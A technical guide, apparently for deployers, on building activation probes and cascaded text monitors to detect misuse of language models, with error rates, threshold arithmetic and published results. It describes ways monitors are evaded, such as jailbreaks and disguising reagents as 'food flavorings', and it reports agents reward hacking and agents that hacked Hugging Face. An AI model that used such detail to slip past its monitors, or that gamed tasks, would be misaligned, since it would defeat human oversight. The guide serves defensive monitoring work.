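Alfano and colleagues label conversations in chunks, each a stretch of text that makes up one request, action or explanation. In one of their synthetic conversations, a user claims to be closing down a billing system. The user first asks the model to check which machines it can reach and list what is on them, and later asks it to overwrite a ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover the original. The labels mark two chunks as harmful: the request to overwrite the ledger, and the chunk in which the model plans and runs the command. With one label for the whole conversation, the training data would show only that something in its 9,473 tokens was harmful.

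A language model first divides the conversation into chunks. A language-model judge then answers a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk, using only the conversation up to that point. If the judge is unsure, the system asks more specific questions or follows both possible answers. The chunk gets a label only if every route leads to the same verdict. Otherwise it stays in the training data as unlabelled context. In the test set, fewer than one chunk in a thousand had no label.

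Alfano and colleagues tested whether chunk labels were worth the extra work by training three pairs of probes that differed only in their labels. In one pair, the probe trained with chunk labels scored 0.900 on the same version of AUROC at finding harmful requests, and the one trained with conversation labels scored 0.641. For harmful assistance from the model, the scores were 0.863 and 0.614. But the probe trained with conversation labels was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The other two pairs gave similar results. A deployer therefore needs chunk labels if it wants to interrupt the model at the right moment, but conversation labels are enough if it only wants to pick out conversations for someone to review the next day.

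The weak point in this method is the judge, which labelled both the training set and the test set. The published scores therefore measure how well the probe agrees with a judge that makes mistakes. The researchers read chunks that the probe had flagged but the judge had called harmless, taken from conversations that contained harm elsewhere, and many looked harmful. This suggests that the probe sometimes catches harm the judge misses, but they didn't correct the labels or measure how often this happens. A deployer that uses a language model as its judge should have a specialist check a sample of the labels, including the harmless ones.

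Labelling is also likely to be one of the more expensive steps. The average Iris training conversation has about 40,000 tokens. If the average chunk is halfway through its conversation, a judge that makes one call per chunk has to process about 20 billion tokens in total, and this judge makes several calls per chunk. Caching reduces the cost because consecutive chunks share most of their text, but a small deployer should still start with a few hundred conversations.

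### Which layer, and which tokens

In Khatri's test, the earliest layer was the worst, and the other four were too close to rank using 300 test comments. Alfano and colleagues tried layers 23, 26 and 30 of Beam, counting from zero. On their validation data, layer 26 was best for some kinds of probe and layer 30 for others. They tested these layers with different training settings for six kinds of probe, 648 combinations in all. A script can run through the combinations without anyone supervising it.

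Which tokens to read depends more on the job. Khatri's probe reads only the last token of the prompt, which is reasonable for a short comment. The median Iris training conversation has 18,600 tokens, and harm can appear anywhere in it, so the Iris probe produces a score at every token.

### Four kinds of probe

If a linear probe, the weighted sum described earlier, scores each token separately, one odd token can set it off. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made this less likely in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by averaging a linear probe's output over neighbouring tokens.

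An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that computes intermediate features from the activation and then adds them up. This lets it learn combinations that a weighted sum can't express, for example that two signals are suspicious together when neither is on its own.

An attention probe takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. The version that needs the least compute learns one fixed rule for assigning the weights. Global attention needs more compute. It compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the conversation.

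A recurrent probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at each token. The Iris probe is of this kind. It reduces Beam's 5,120-number activation to 64 features and passes them to a minGRU, a simple recurrent unit whose summary has 128 numbers. For each number in the summary, the update is:

new value = (1 − *g*) × old value + *g* × candidate

The unit uses the current token to compute the candidate and *g*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the summary the candidate replaces, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1. Suppose a harmful request has pushed one number in the summary up to 0.9, and the model then refuses. If each token of the refusal has *g* = 0.5 and a candidate of 0, the number falls to 0.45 after one token and to about 0.06 after four. The probe can therefore raise an alert at the request and drop it during the refusal. A final linear step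 turns the summary into a score.

Alfano and colleagues compared six kinds of probe, four of which appear below. The scores are again AUROC up to a 10% false-positive rate.

| Probe | How it uses earlier tokens | Finding harmful chunks | Finding harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | It doesn't | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention with a fixed rule | Weighted average | 0.786 | 0.930 |
| Global attention | Compares each new token with all earlier ones | 0.871 | 0.951 |
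| Recurrent (Iris) | Running summary | 0.884 | 0.950 |

The kind of probe makes little difference to finding harmful conversations, but it matters a good deal for finding the harmful chunk. Attention with a fixed rule did worst at finding the chunk. It averages over everything so far, so its score is slow to fall once the harmful part is over, and it keeps flagging harmless text. A similar probe did best in McKenzie and colleagues' development tests, probably because they scored whole conversations.

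The comparison leaves out the plain linear probe, so it doesn't show how much any of this adds to the simplest option. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, found that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size. Retraining a copy of the model's final layer as a detector worked much better, beating separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. A deployer with the weights could do this too, but would have to run an extra layer for every token it checks.

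### Training on the tokens that matter

Labels apply to chunks, but the probe scores tokens, so training needs a rule for connecting the two. Giving every token its chunk's label trains the probe to score the words "Now run the" as harmful whenever something harmful comes after them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues introduced a better rule, the softmax-weighted loss, and Alfano and colleagues use a variant of it.

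Let *s* be the probe's output for a token before the sigmoid. The loss for one token is the usual one for a yes-or-no classifier:

- in a harmful chunk, loss = −log(sigmoid(*s*))
- in a harmless chunk, loss = −log(1 − sigmoid(*s*))

A low output is costly in a harmful chunk and a high output is costly in a harmless one. The loss for the whole chunk is a weighted average over its tokens:

chunk loss = Σ αₜ × (loss of token *t*), where αₜ = e^(*s*ₜ/η) / Σᵢ e^(*s*ᵢ/η)

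The weights α add up to 1, and the highest-scoring tokens get the largest weights. The temperature, η, controls how uneven the weights are.

For a chunk of three tokens with outputs of −2, 0 and 1, setting η to 1 gives weights of about 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71. If the chunk is harmful, its loss is 0.48, compared with 1.04 for a plain average, because the high output on the third token gives the low output on the first little weight. If the chunk is harmless, its loss is 1.11, compared with 0.71 for a plain average, because most of the weight falls on the token most likely to cause a false alarm. The Iris probe uses η = 0.1, which would give the top token in this example more than 99.9% of the weight.

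Alfano and colleagues treat the weights as constants when they update the probe, so training can lower the loss only by improving the scores. An engineer can write the whole rule in a few lines of PyTorch. It is worth including because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the weighting and the smoothing were both crucial to their probes' performance.

### How much data is enough

Alfano and colleagues trained the Iris design on samples of increasing size, from 10 labelled chunks up to the full set of about a million. Detection kept improving, with no clear plateau. The recurrent probe did about as well as the MLP at 10,000 chunks and was better at locating harm only above that size. They trained only one probe for most of the larger sizes, so small differences there could be due to chance.

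At the Iris average of about 20 chunks per conversation, 10,000 chunks is roughly 500 conversations. A deployer with that many or fewer would probably lose nothing by using an MLP. If it has very little data, it should also stop training early, because more passes over the same data can make the probe worse on new conversations.

When labels are scarce, a deployer can also use prompted probing. This means giving the monitored model the text along with a description of what to look for, then training a linear probe on the resulting activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), from OpenAI, recommends this method for its data efficiency where the operator has the extra compute it requires. On live traffic it adds considerable computation, because the model has to process text it otherwise wouldn't.

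### Setting the threshold

Khatri used a threshold of 0.5, which is fine for a demonstration. For live use, the deployer should score a set of harmless conversations that weren't used to train the probe, then choose a threshold that only 1% of those scores exceed, or whatever share of false alarms the deployer can tolerate.

Alfano and colleagues first set separate thresholds for requests and answers, because harmless requests and harmless answers score in different ranges. They then move both thresholds by the same amount until the probe flags the chosen share of harmless conversations. A conversation counts as flagged if any chunk in it crosses its threshold. They count by conversation because a single false alarm can interrupt a long session.

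This step needs more harmless data than a beginner might expect. Khatri's test set had about 150 harmless comments, so a 1% false-positive rate would mean one or two false alarms, too few to estimate the rate reliably. Reflection had 3,846 harmless validation conversations, and Iris flagged 38 of them at the 1% setting, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. A deployer aiming for 0.1% would need about ten times as many conversations for the same precision.

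The harmless conversations should also resemble the traffic the monitor will check. Reflection's validation set was deliberately difficult. At the threshold where Iris flagged 5% of that set, it flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. Setting the threshold on conversations that are too easy is a worse mistake, because it could flood a security team with false alarms.

### Deploying and retraining

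Khatri's example code saves each probe with a small file that records the layer, the kind of activation and the token position. Undercurrent uses this file to set up the live probe, so it reads the same vector as in training. Loading it took 20 lines of code.

Each new model needs a new probe, but the deployer can reuse the labelled conversations by running them through the new model and collecting its activations. Reflection did something similar when it ran conversations written by other models through Beam. Reused conversations work slightly less well than ones the new model wrote itself. On conversations written by Beam, a probe trained on DeepSeek's conversations scored 0.897, while one trained on Beam's own scored 0.926.

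Retraining a probe is practical even at Reflection's scale. The Iris training set contains 2.1 billion tokens, which one eight-GPU machine could process in about 42 hours at the 14,000 tokens per second that Goodfire achieved with Kimi K2 Thinking. Storing one layer's activations would take about 22 terabytes at the usual precision, so a builder with less disk space would have to train the probe on activations as the model produces them. Changing the policy takes more work because the conversations have to be labelled again.

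### Ready-made probes and data

Downloading a finished probe would let a deployer skip most of these steps, but very few are available. Undercurrent comes with none, although Khatri plans to let users share probes through Hugging Face.

Iris is the most tempting candidate because Beam is open. Reflection put Beam's weights on Hugging Face on 16 October 2026, according to same-day reports by Deutscher (2026), *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, and Marshall (2026), *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says the licence is Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Deutscher says the release includes configurations for several popular inference engines.

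Alfano and colleagues thank a colleague for "helping to integrate ICP [the Iris probe] into the open-source ecosystem", but they mention no download of the probe's weights or training data. Without those, an outsider can follow the method but has to find the million labelled chunks themselves.

Anthropic has released a more general tool for popular open models: language models trained to describe an activation in words (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). These could help an engineer investigate a puzzling alert. They can't replace a probe, because each one starts as a full copy of the model whose activations it describes and is far too slow to run on every token.

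Labelled text is much easier to find, and it works with any model. *When benchmarks lie*, a LessWrong post about detecting malicious prompts, uses 18 public datasets covering ordinary business requests, harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents and attempts to extract secrets. For cyber misuse, Meta's CyberSecEval includes both harmful requests and harmless ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. These public datasets are good enough for a first probe, but they won't match a deployer's particular mix of customers, documents and tools, so the deployer still has to set the threshold using its own traffic.

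### Who can do the work

An ordinary machine-learning engineer can collect activations, compare layers, train the probe and set the threshold. The mathematics is no harder than for any other small classifier. Connecting the probe to the inference engine is the less familiar part.

The policy needs a domain specialist. An engineer with no security background can't reliably tell an authorised penetration test from a real attack, so they can't reliably check the judge's labels. The expertise doesn't carry over between subjects. Alfano and colleagues hope to extend their method to biological weapons, and expect to need new training data, policies and evaluations.

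Language models can now do much of the work in between. At Reflection, they played the attacker, simulated the tools' output, divided the conversations into chunks and labelled them. Google has also begun to automate the engineer's part. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports early success in using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve code, to search for better probe designs.

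No source gives the working time needed to build a production probe. The Iris paper has five authors, who thank four other people for help with vendor data, infrastructure and open-source integration. A deployer with a narrower policy and a working serving tool could probably build a probe with one engineer and some of a specialist's time, at least if the probe only selects conversations for review.

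If the probe will block people, the deployer also needs a red team, because some will try to get round it. It can hire one, as Reflection did with Gray Swan's automated attacker, but the red team has to attack the probe itself. Gray Swan's attacker worked against Beam without feedback from Iris, and Alfano and colleagues later replayed its successful attacks to the probe. The replay showed how many existing attacks the probe would catch, but an attacker who can see which attempts trigger an alert may find others that don't.

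## How much harm do probes catch, and how many false alarms do they raise?

In published tests, the best probes catch most harmful sessions, about as many as a large general-purpose language model that reads the text. False alarms are the bigger problem. Harmful sessions are so rare in most live traffic that a probe which wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones can raise more than a hundred false alerts for every real one. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore use probes to pick out suspicious cases, which a slower monitor then examines. A deployer that only wants to log suspicious sessions can manage with a probe alone, but one that wants to block users will usually need the second monitor too.

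### Chunks, queries and sessions

A monitor's error rates depend heavily on whether researchers count chunks or sessions. At one threshold, Alfano and colleagues found that the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in harmless sessions but 5.44% of the sessions themselves, because one false alarm flags the whole session. Recall also changes, because the harmful sessions in their test set contain about nine harmful chunks each, and a monitor has to catch only one of them to flag the session.

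Anthropic reports rates per query, meaning a single request to the model, so they look lower than rates per session. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 1% of 20-query sessions would contain one. In practice the share would be lower, because someone who asks one borderline question often asks several, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer sessions.

### Early results on Llama

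McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used text written by GPT-4o to train probes to detect high-stakes conversations. They tested the probes on six existing datasets, which included medical dialogues, requests involving tools and messages about mental health. GPT-4o rated how much was at stake in each text on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers threw out the texts with middling ratings or low confidence, then balanced the rest so that half of each test set was high-stakes.

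Even on these fairly clear cases, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They see more promise in using a probe as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20 to 40%, at which it catches far more. Live traffic would probably be harder, since it includes the ambiguous cases they removed.

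The researchers took a probe they had trained on synthetic text and trained it further on labelled examples from the datasets it would face. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved it noticeably. With more, it outperformed Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest language model they had prompted. The synthetic text still helped even when they had 256 real examples. A deployer could label 32 conversations in an afternoon, although finding 16 harmful ones may take longer.

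### Iris against text monitors

The results for Iris are newer and much better, and they concern actual misuse. Alfano and colleagues tested it on 6,282 sessions not used in training, 2,828 of which contained something harmful. They compared it with three general-purpose models acting as text monitors: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each text monitor received the policy and scored every chunk from 0 to 100, with the earlier conversation as context.

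The researchers set every monitor's thresholds in the way described earlier, so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless validation sessions (the "5% setting") or at most 1% (the "1% setting"). The rates on the test set came out slightly different:

| | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
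| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% | 0.98% | 1.22% |
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

At the 5% setting, the two are almost equal at finding harmful sessions. Iris is much better at finding the harmful part, although it also flags more harmless chunks. When Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors over the whole range of false-positive rates up to 10%, Iris kept a clear lead on chunks. At the 1% setting, it leads on sessions too. (GLM-5.3 Flash did better than Kimi K3 there, catching 73.3% of harmful sessions, but still less well than Iris.)

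Most of the harmless chunks that Iris flagged came from harmful sessions. At the 5% setting, it flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. These false alarms hardly matter to a reviewer, because the session deserved attention anyway. They matter more if a system interrupts the model, because it might cut off a refusal. Some of them may also be due to the possible labelling errors described earlier.

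A deployer that only needs to find harmful sessions could use the MLP probe, which is simpler than Iris and processes one token at a time. It caught 92.7% of harmful sessions and flagged 5.27% of harmless ones. At the 1% setting, it caught 75.7% of harmful sessions.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Reflection AI built the model, the probe and the test. Also, one automated judge labelled both the training and test sets, so Iris could learn from a million examples how that judge applies the policy, while the text monitors had only a prompt. A language model fine-tuned on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison.

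The results also varied with the data source. At the 1% setting, Iris caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from the synthetic red-teaming campaign and flagged 0.21% of harmless ones. On deployment data, which is the better guide to live use, it caught 72.7% of harmful sessions and flagged 1.32% of harmless ones.

Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares a linear probe with two fine-tuned text classifiers. Researchers trained the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One text classifier was a small model made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was about a third of its size. The researchers set all three to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and ran them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model.

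The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it, but some of the others may have failed because the model refused or gave a useless answer, so the share the probe caught could be lower than 98.6%. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did, which would be a nuisance for a deployer whose users include chemists. It read every layer of the model, and versions that read fewer layers did worse.

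The two comparisons suggest that a well-trained probe is about as accurate as a small text classifier trained for the same job. The probe can outperform a much larger model that has only been given instructions, especially at locating the harmful part of a long session.

### Coding sessions, single requests and recorded attacks

Alfano and colleagues also ran Iris on data outside their main test set, with the thresholds unchanged. The most reassuring result comes from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. Of 3,217 harmless sessions, Iris flagged 18 at the 5% setting (the 0.56% mentioned earlier) and three at the 1% setting. The text monitors flagged fewer, with zero to three at the 5% setting and none at the 1% setting. The methods aren't quite comparable, because the text monitors gave each session a single score (or one per part, if it was very long), while Iris scored every token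 and so had many more chances to raise a false alarm.

Text monitors also had the advantage on isolated requests. CyberSecEval supplied 1,000 harmful requests about hacking techniques and 750 harmless security questions, each a single prompt with no conversation around it. These are the results for Iris and Kimi K3:

| | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, 1% setting | 67.6% | 2.00% |
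| Kimi K3, 1% setting | 57.6% | 0.13% |
| Iris, 5% setting | 78.7% | 5.73% |
| Kimi K3, 5% setting | 75.5% | 2.93% |

Iris caught more at both settings but also raised more false alarms, so the table alone doesn't show which is better. Over all thresholds, Iris had the highest AUROC in the test, 0.962. But when Alfano and colleagues looked only at false-positive rates below 10%, the range deployers care about, all three text monitors did better than Iris. The differences are small, and a likely reason for them is that Iris was trained on long sessions with tools rather than single questions. A deployer whose product answers one-off questions therefore has less reason to expect a probe to beat a text monitor.

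In the third test, the researchers replayed successful attacks on Beam. Gray Swan's automated attacker had tried to make Beam carry out 88 harmful behaviours, and 8.27% of its attempts had succeeded. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged about 93% of the successful attempts, so only 0.56% of all attempts both succeeded and escaped the probe. Most alerts came before the answer began.

A determined attacker needs only one success, though, so the count by behaviour also matters. The attacker succeeded at least once with 77 of the 88 behaviours before monitoring, and still had at least one undetected success with 16 of them when Iris was used. A real attacker might do better, since this one had no chance to adapt to Iris.

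### Few attackers, many false alarms

In the Iris test set, 45% of sessions were harmful. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2,660 harmful sessions and about 190 harmless ones, so 93% of its alerts were correct. A deployer would see a much lower percentage on live traffic, where the share of harmful sessions (the base rate) is usually far smaller.

The share of alerts that are real depends on the recall *r*, the false-positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*:

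share of real alerts = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a deployer handles a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. At the 5% setting, Iris caught 94.1% of harmful sessions, so it would catch about 94 of these. It would also flag 5.44% of the other 999,900, raising about 54,400 false alarms, so only about 1 alert in 580 would be real.

A stricter threshold helps a great deal. At the 1% setting, the same probe would catch 80 malicious sessions and raise about 9,800 false alarms. The deployer would lose 14 real cases and avoid more than 44,000 false alarms. The third row of the table assumes that the harmless traffic resembles SWE-chat, where the false-positive rate at the 1% setting was 0.09%:

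| Iris on a million sessions, 100 of them malicious | Malicious sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% setting | 94 | 54,400 | 1 in 580 |
| 1% setting | 80 | 9,800 | 1 in 123 |
| 1% setting, harmless traffic is ordinary coding | 80 | 900 | 1 in 12 |

The last row is the least certain. It is based on three false alarms in 3,217 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.27%. It also assumes that recall stays the same. Still, it shows that the type of harmless traffic can matter as much as the threshold.

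The base rate of 100 in a million is only an illustration. Few deployers know their own base rate, and it varies enormously with the behaviour they are looking for. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max reward hacked in 50 to 96% of runs on three common agent benchmarks. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by cheating, for example by copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem. If half the runs were hacks, about 95% of the alerts from a probe with 94.1% recall and a 5.44% false-positive rate would be real. A probe this accurate would therefore be very useful for checking agents on such tasks, even though it would be nearly unusable on its own for finding rare criminals.

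### Adding a second stage

In a cascade, a false alarm in the first stage adds only a little computation, so the probe can have a low threshold. This keeps its recall high, and the second stage clears most of the false alarms.

Suppose the deployer in the example keeps the 5% setting and sends every flagged session to a text monitor that clears 99% of the harmless ones and confirms 90% of the malicious ones. That would leave 85 real alerts and about 540 false alarms, so about 1 alert in 7 would be real. Together, the probe and text monitor would catch slightly more malicious sessions than the probe alone at the 1% setting, with about one-eighteenth as many false alarms.

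Whether a second stage can reach 99% depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the probe. If Kimi K3 served as the second stage at its own 5% setting, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, it would clear about 94% of the harmless sessions, leaving about 3,200 false alarms. In practice it would probably clear fewer, because a text monitor is more likely to flag a harmless session that the probe also flags, such as an authorised penetration test.

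Probes and text monitors seem to make fairly different mistakes, as McKenzie and colleagues' averaged scores suggested. Their cascade also beat either method alone for the same amount of computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers used the test data to choose how much weight to give each score, which makes the result look slightly too good, but equal weights did nearly as well.

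The two studies send different conversations to the second stage. McKenzie and colleagues sent those the probe was least sure about, which they defined as those with scores nearest the median. With a budget of 20%, the language model would receive every conversation between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This makes sense when half the conversations are high-stakes, because the median then falls near the boundary between high-stakes and other conversations. On live traffic, the median conversation is harmless, so a deployer looking for rare misuse should send the highest-scoring conversations, as Anthropic does.

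### Anthropic's cascade on live traffic

Anthropic's figures are the most useful ones for judging whether a cascade can block users. The cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the same weapons-related requests. A linear probe scores each exchange while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the user's message and the answer so far, and the system combines the two outputs:

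final score = 0.55 × probe output + 0.45 × classifier output

The probe and classifier scores are both raw outputs, before the sigmoid. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.7, or about 0.33 after the sigmoid. The classifier's output can therefore outweigh the probe's, but only if it is further from zero.

Both stages judge the answer together with the question, because attackers had evaded monitors that read only the answer. Some had told the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", so a recipe looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the instruction. A probe gets this context automatically, through the model's attention to earlier text.

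From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the cascade on production traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a system makes decisions without acting on them. Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 to the classifier, which cleared about 99% of them. The system would have refused the other 500 or so, which is 0.05% of all queries. Some of these may have been real attempts to get help with weapons, so the false alarm rate is at most 0.05%.

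For comparison, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that the first version of Anthropic's system, *Constitutional Classifiers*, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The probe deserves only a little of the credit for the improvement. The 2026 paper compares four systems, and the older design, without a probe, already had a refusal rate of 0.073%:

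| System | Queries refused on production traffic | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade of a probe and a text classifier | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The probe mainly saved computation. The last system used about an eighth as much as the cascade of two text classifiers and refused slightly more queries.

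Anthropic doesn't measure recall on production traffic, which would require knowing about the attacks it missed. Instead, it paid people to attack the system. A serious jailbreak had to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. In 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the red team found one serious jailbreak and none that worked on all eight questions. The paper calls this the strongest result of the four. But at the rate found for the cascade of two text classifiers, the same number of attempts would have produced between one and two serious jailbreaks. The result is therefore good evidence that using less computation did no obvious damage, but not that the probe made the system harder to break.

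A deployer can't repeat this test, because Claude's weights and traffic are private, but it can copy the test's design and Anthropic's method of setting thresholds on an open-weight model. Anthropic set the two systems without a cascade to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations, and they refused less than that on production traffic. WildChat therefore gave a reasonable, slightly high estimate of the refusal rate, but it may not do so for a deployer whose users are very different from ChatGPT's.

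The low refusal rate may not carry over to other kinds of harm. Few people ask an assistant about nerve agents for ordinary reasons, while programmers scan networks and read exploit code every day. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* addresses this harder problem by combining a probe with a prompted language model. It measures false positives separately on several kinds of harmless traffic, including "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, and long samples of random traffic. Deployers would benefit from doing the same, because an average over easy and hard traffic can hide a high false-positive rate on requests from their security staff. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest of research papers, notes that known jailbreaks still got past every method in Google's study more than 1% of the time.

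OpenAI uses a longer cascade to monitor its own agents inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls the activation probes "layer 0". The next layers are a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Each layer should receive fewer cases than the one before, so OpenAI can spend more on each case.

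Monitoring with more layers can still give the wrong verdict. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. Its small team spent roughly $400,000 on API credits to have language models read them, and was still unsure whether those models had reported the agents' behaviour accurately. Most deployers' sessions are far shorter, but the same doubt applies to any second stage. Someone should regularly read a sample of the sessions that the second stage clears, as well as the ones it confirms.

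### Log, review or block

How many false alarms a deployer can accept depends on what happens after an alert. The limits below are rough, and a deployer with patient users or a large security team could exceed them.

| Response to an alert | Cost of a false alarm | Tolerable share of harmless sessions | Monitor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the session | Storage | 5% or more | Probe alone |
| Send it to a text monitor | One or more model calls | About 5% | Probe alone |
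| Send it to a person | Minutes of staff time | 1% at 10,000 sessions a month, 0.05% at a million | Probe alone at low volume, cascade at high volume |
| Stop the answer | An interrupted user | About 0.1% | Usually a cascade |

Deployers can nearly always keep logs. Logs have little value if nobody reads them, but a deployer can use them to search past sessions after learning of an attack, or to notice that one account has raised twenty alerts in a week. Twenty alerts are stronger evidence of misuse than one, but not twenty times stronger, because a penetration tester may trigger the probe every day for legitimate reasons.

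Whether people can review the alerts depends mostly on how many there are. If each one takes ten minutes, the alerts from the million sessions in the example would take about 9,100 hours to review at the 5% setting and 1,650 hours, roughly one person's working year, at the 1% setting. The cascade would reduce this to about 100 hours. Many deployers are much smaller. A company with 10,000 sessions a month would get about 100 alerts at the 1% setting, which one person could read in two or three days, so it could start with a probe and no second stage. At the same base rate, it would have only one malicious session a month, and the reviewer would need to stay alert through many false alarms.

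Blocking requires the lowest false-alarm rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the original system's 0.38% refusal rate, together with its extra computation, as an obstacle to deployment, and treats 0.05% as acceptable. On traffic like Reflection's test set, Iris at the 1% setting would interrupt about 1 in 100 harmless sessions, which is too many for most products. On ordinary coding traffic, it would interrupt about 1 in 1,000, so a deployer might reasonably block on the probe alone there after checking the rate on its own sessions.

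A deployer that wants to act during a session also has to consider when the alert comes. Among the 2,828 harmful sessions in the test by Alfano and colleagues, Iris at the 5% setting raised its first alert as follows:

| First alert | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| During the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56% |
| After the first harmful chunk | 795 | 28% |
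| Never | 168 | 6% |

The 94% recall therefore applies to a deployer that reviews sessions afterwards. Recall is 66% for a deployer that wants to step in by the first harmful chunk. Some of those early alerts may also have been false alarms that happened to come in a harmful session. A late alert can still be useful, because the first harmful chunk is often the user's request, and a probe that misses it may still catch the model as it starts to help.

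The deployer can also respond to an alert without ending the session. Alfano and colleagues suggest steering the model towards a safe answer when the probe raises an alert, then letting it continue once the score has fallen. With an agent, the deployer could hold back only the next tool call until a text monitor has checked it. A false alarm would then delay the user only briefly, so the deployer could tolerate a higher false-positive rate, and a correct alert would still come in time to stop the command.

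## Do probes keep working on a deployer's own traffic and models?

A probe may be less accurate on a deployer's own traffic than it was in testing. Most published error rates come from test data that resembles the probe's training data, but live traffic may be quite different. Accuracy can also fall when the deployer fine-tunes, compresses or replaces the model, though retraining the probe restores most of what was lost. Unfamiliar traffic is harder to deal with, because the general fixes researchers have tried barely help.

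Distribution shift is any difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it is used on. Suppose a bank trains a probe on public jailbreaks and ordinary chat questions, then runs it on an assistant that reads customers' emails. The probe has not learned what a harmless email looks like. If the bank tests it on more jailbreaks and chat questions from the same sources, the probe will score very well, but the bank will learn very little about how it performs on emails.

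### Testing on unfamiliar datasets

The clearest measurement of this effect comes from *When benchmarks lie* (February 2026), by Max Fomin of the security vendor Zenity. Fomin trained linear probes on four open-weight models to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using the 18 public datasets mentioned earlier, which contain about 105,000 prompts. He tested the probes in two ways. For ordinary cross-validation, he shuffled all the prompts together, trained on four fifths of them and tested on the rest, so prompts from every dataset appeared in both the training and test data. For leave-one-dataset-out testing, he trained on every dataset except one, tested on that one, and repeated this for each dataset.

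In cross-validation, the probes' AUROC was above 0.99 on every model. On datasets left entirely out of training, it fell to 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin calculates that cross-validation overstated AUROC by 0.08 to 0.165.

The drop varied a great deal between datasets. These are four of them, on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Contents | Correct, with training data from the same source | Correct, without it |
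|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

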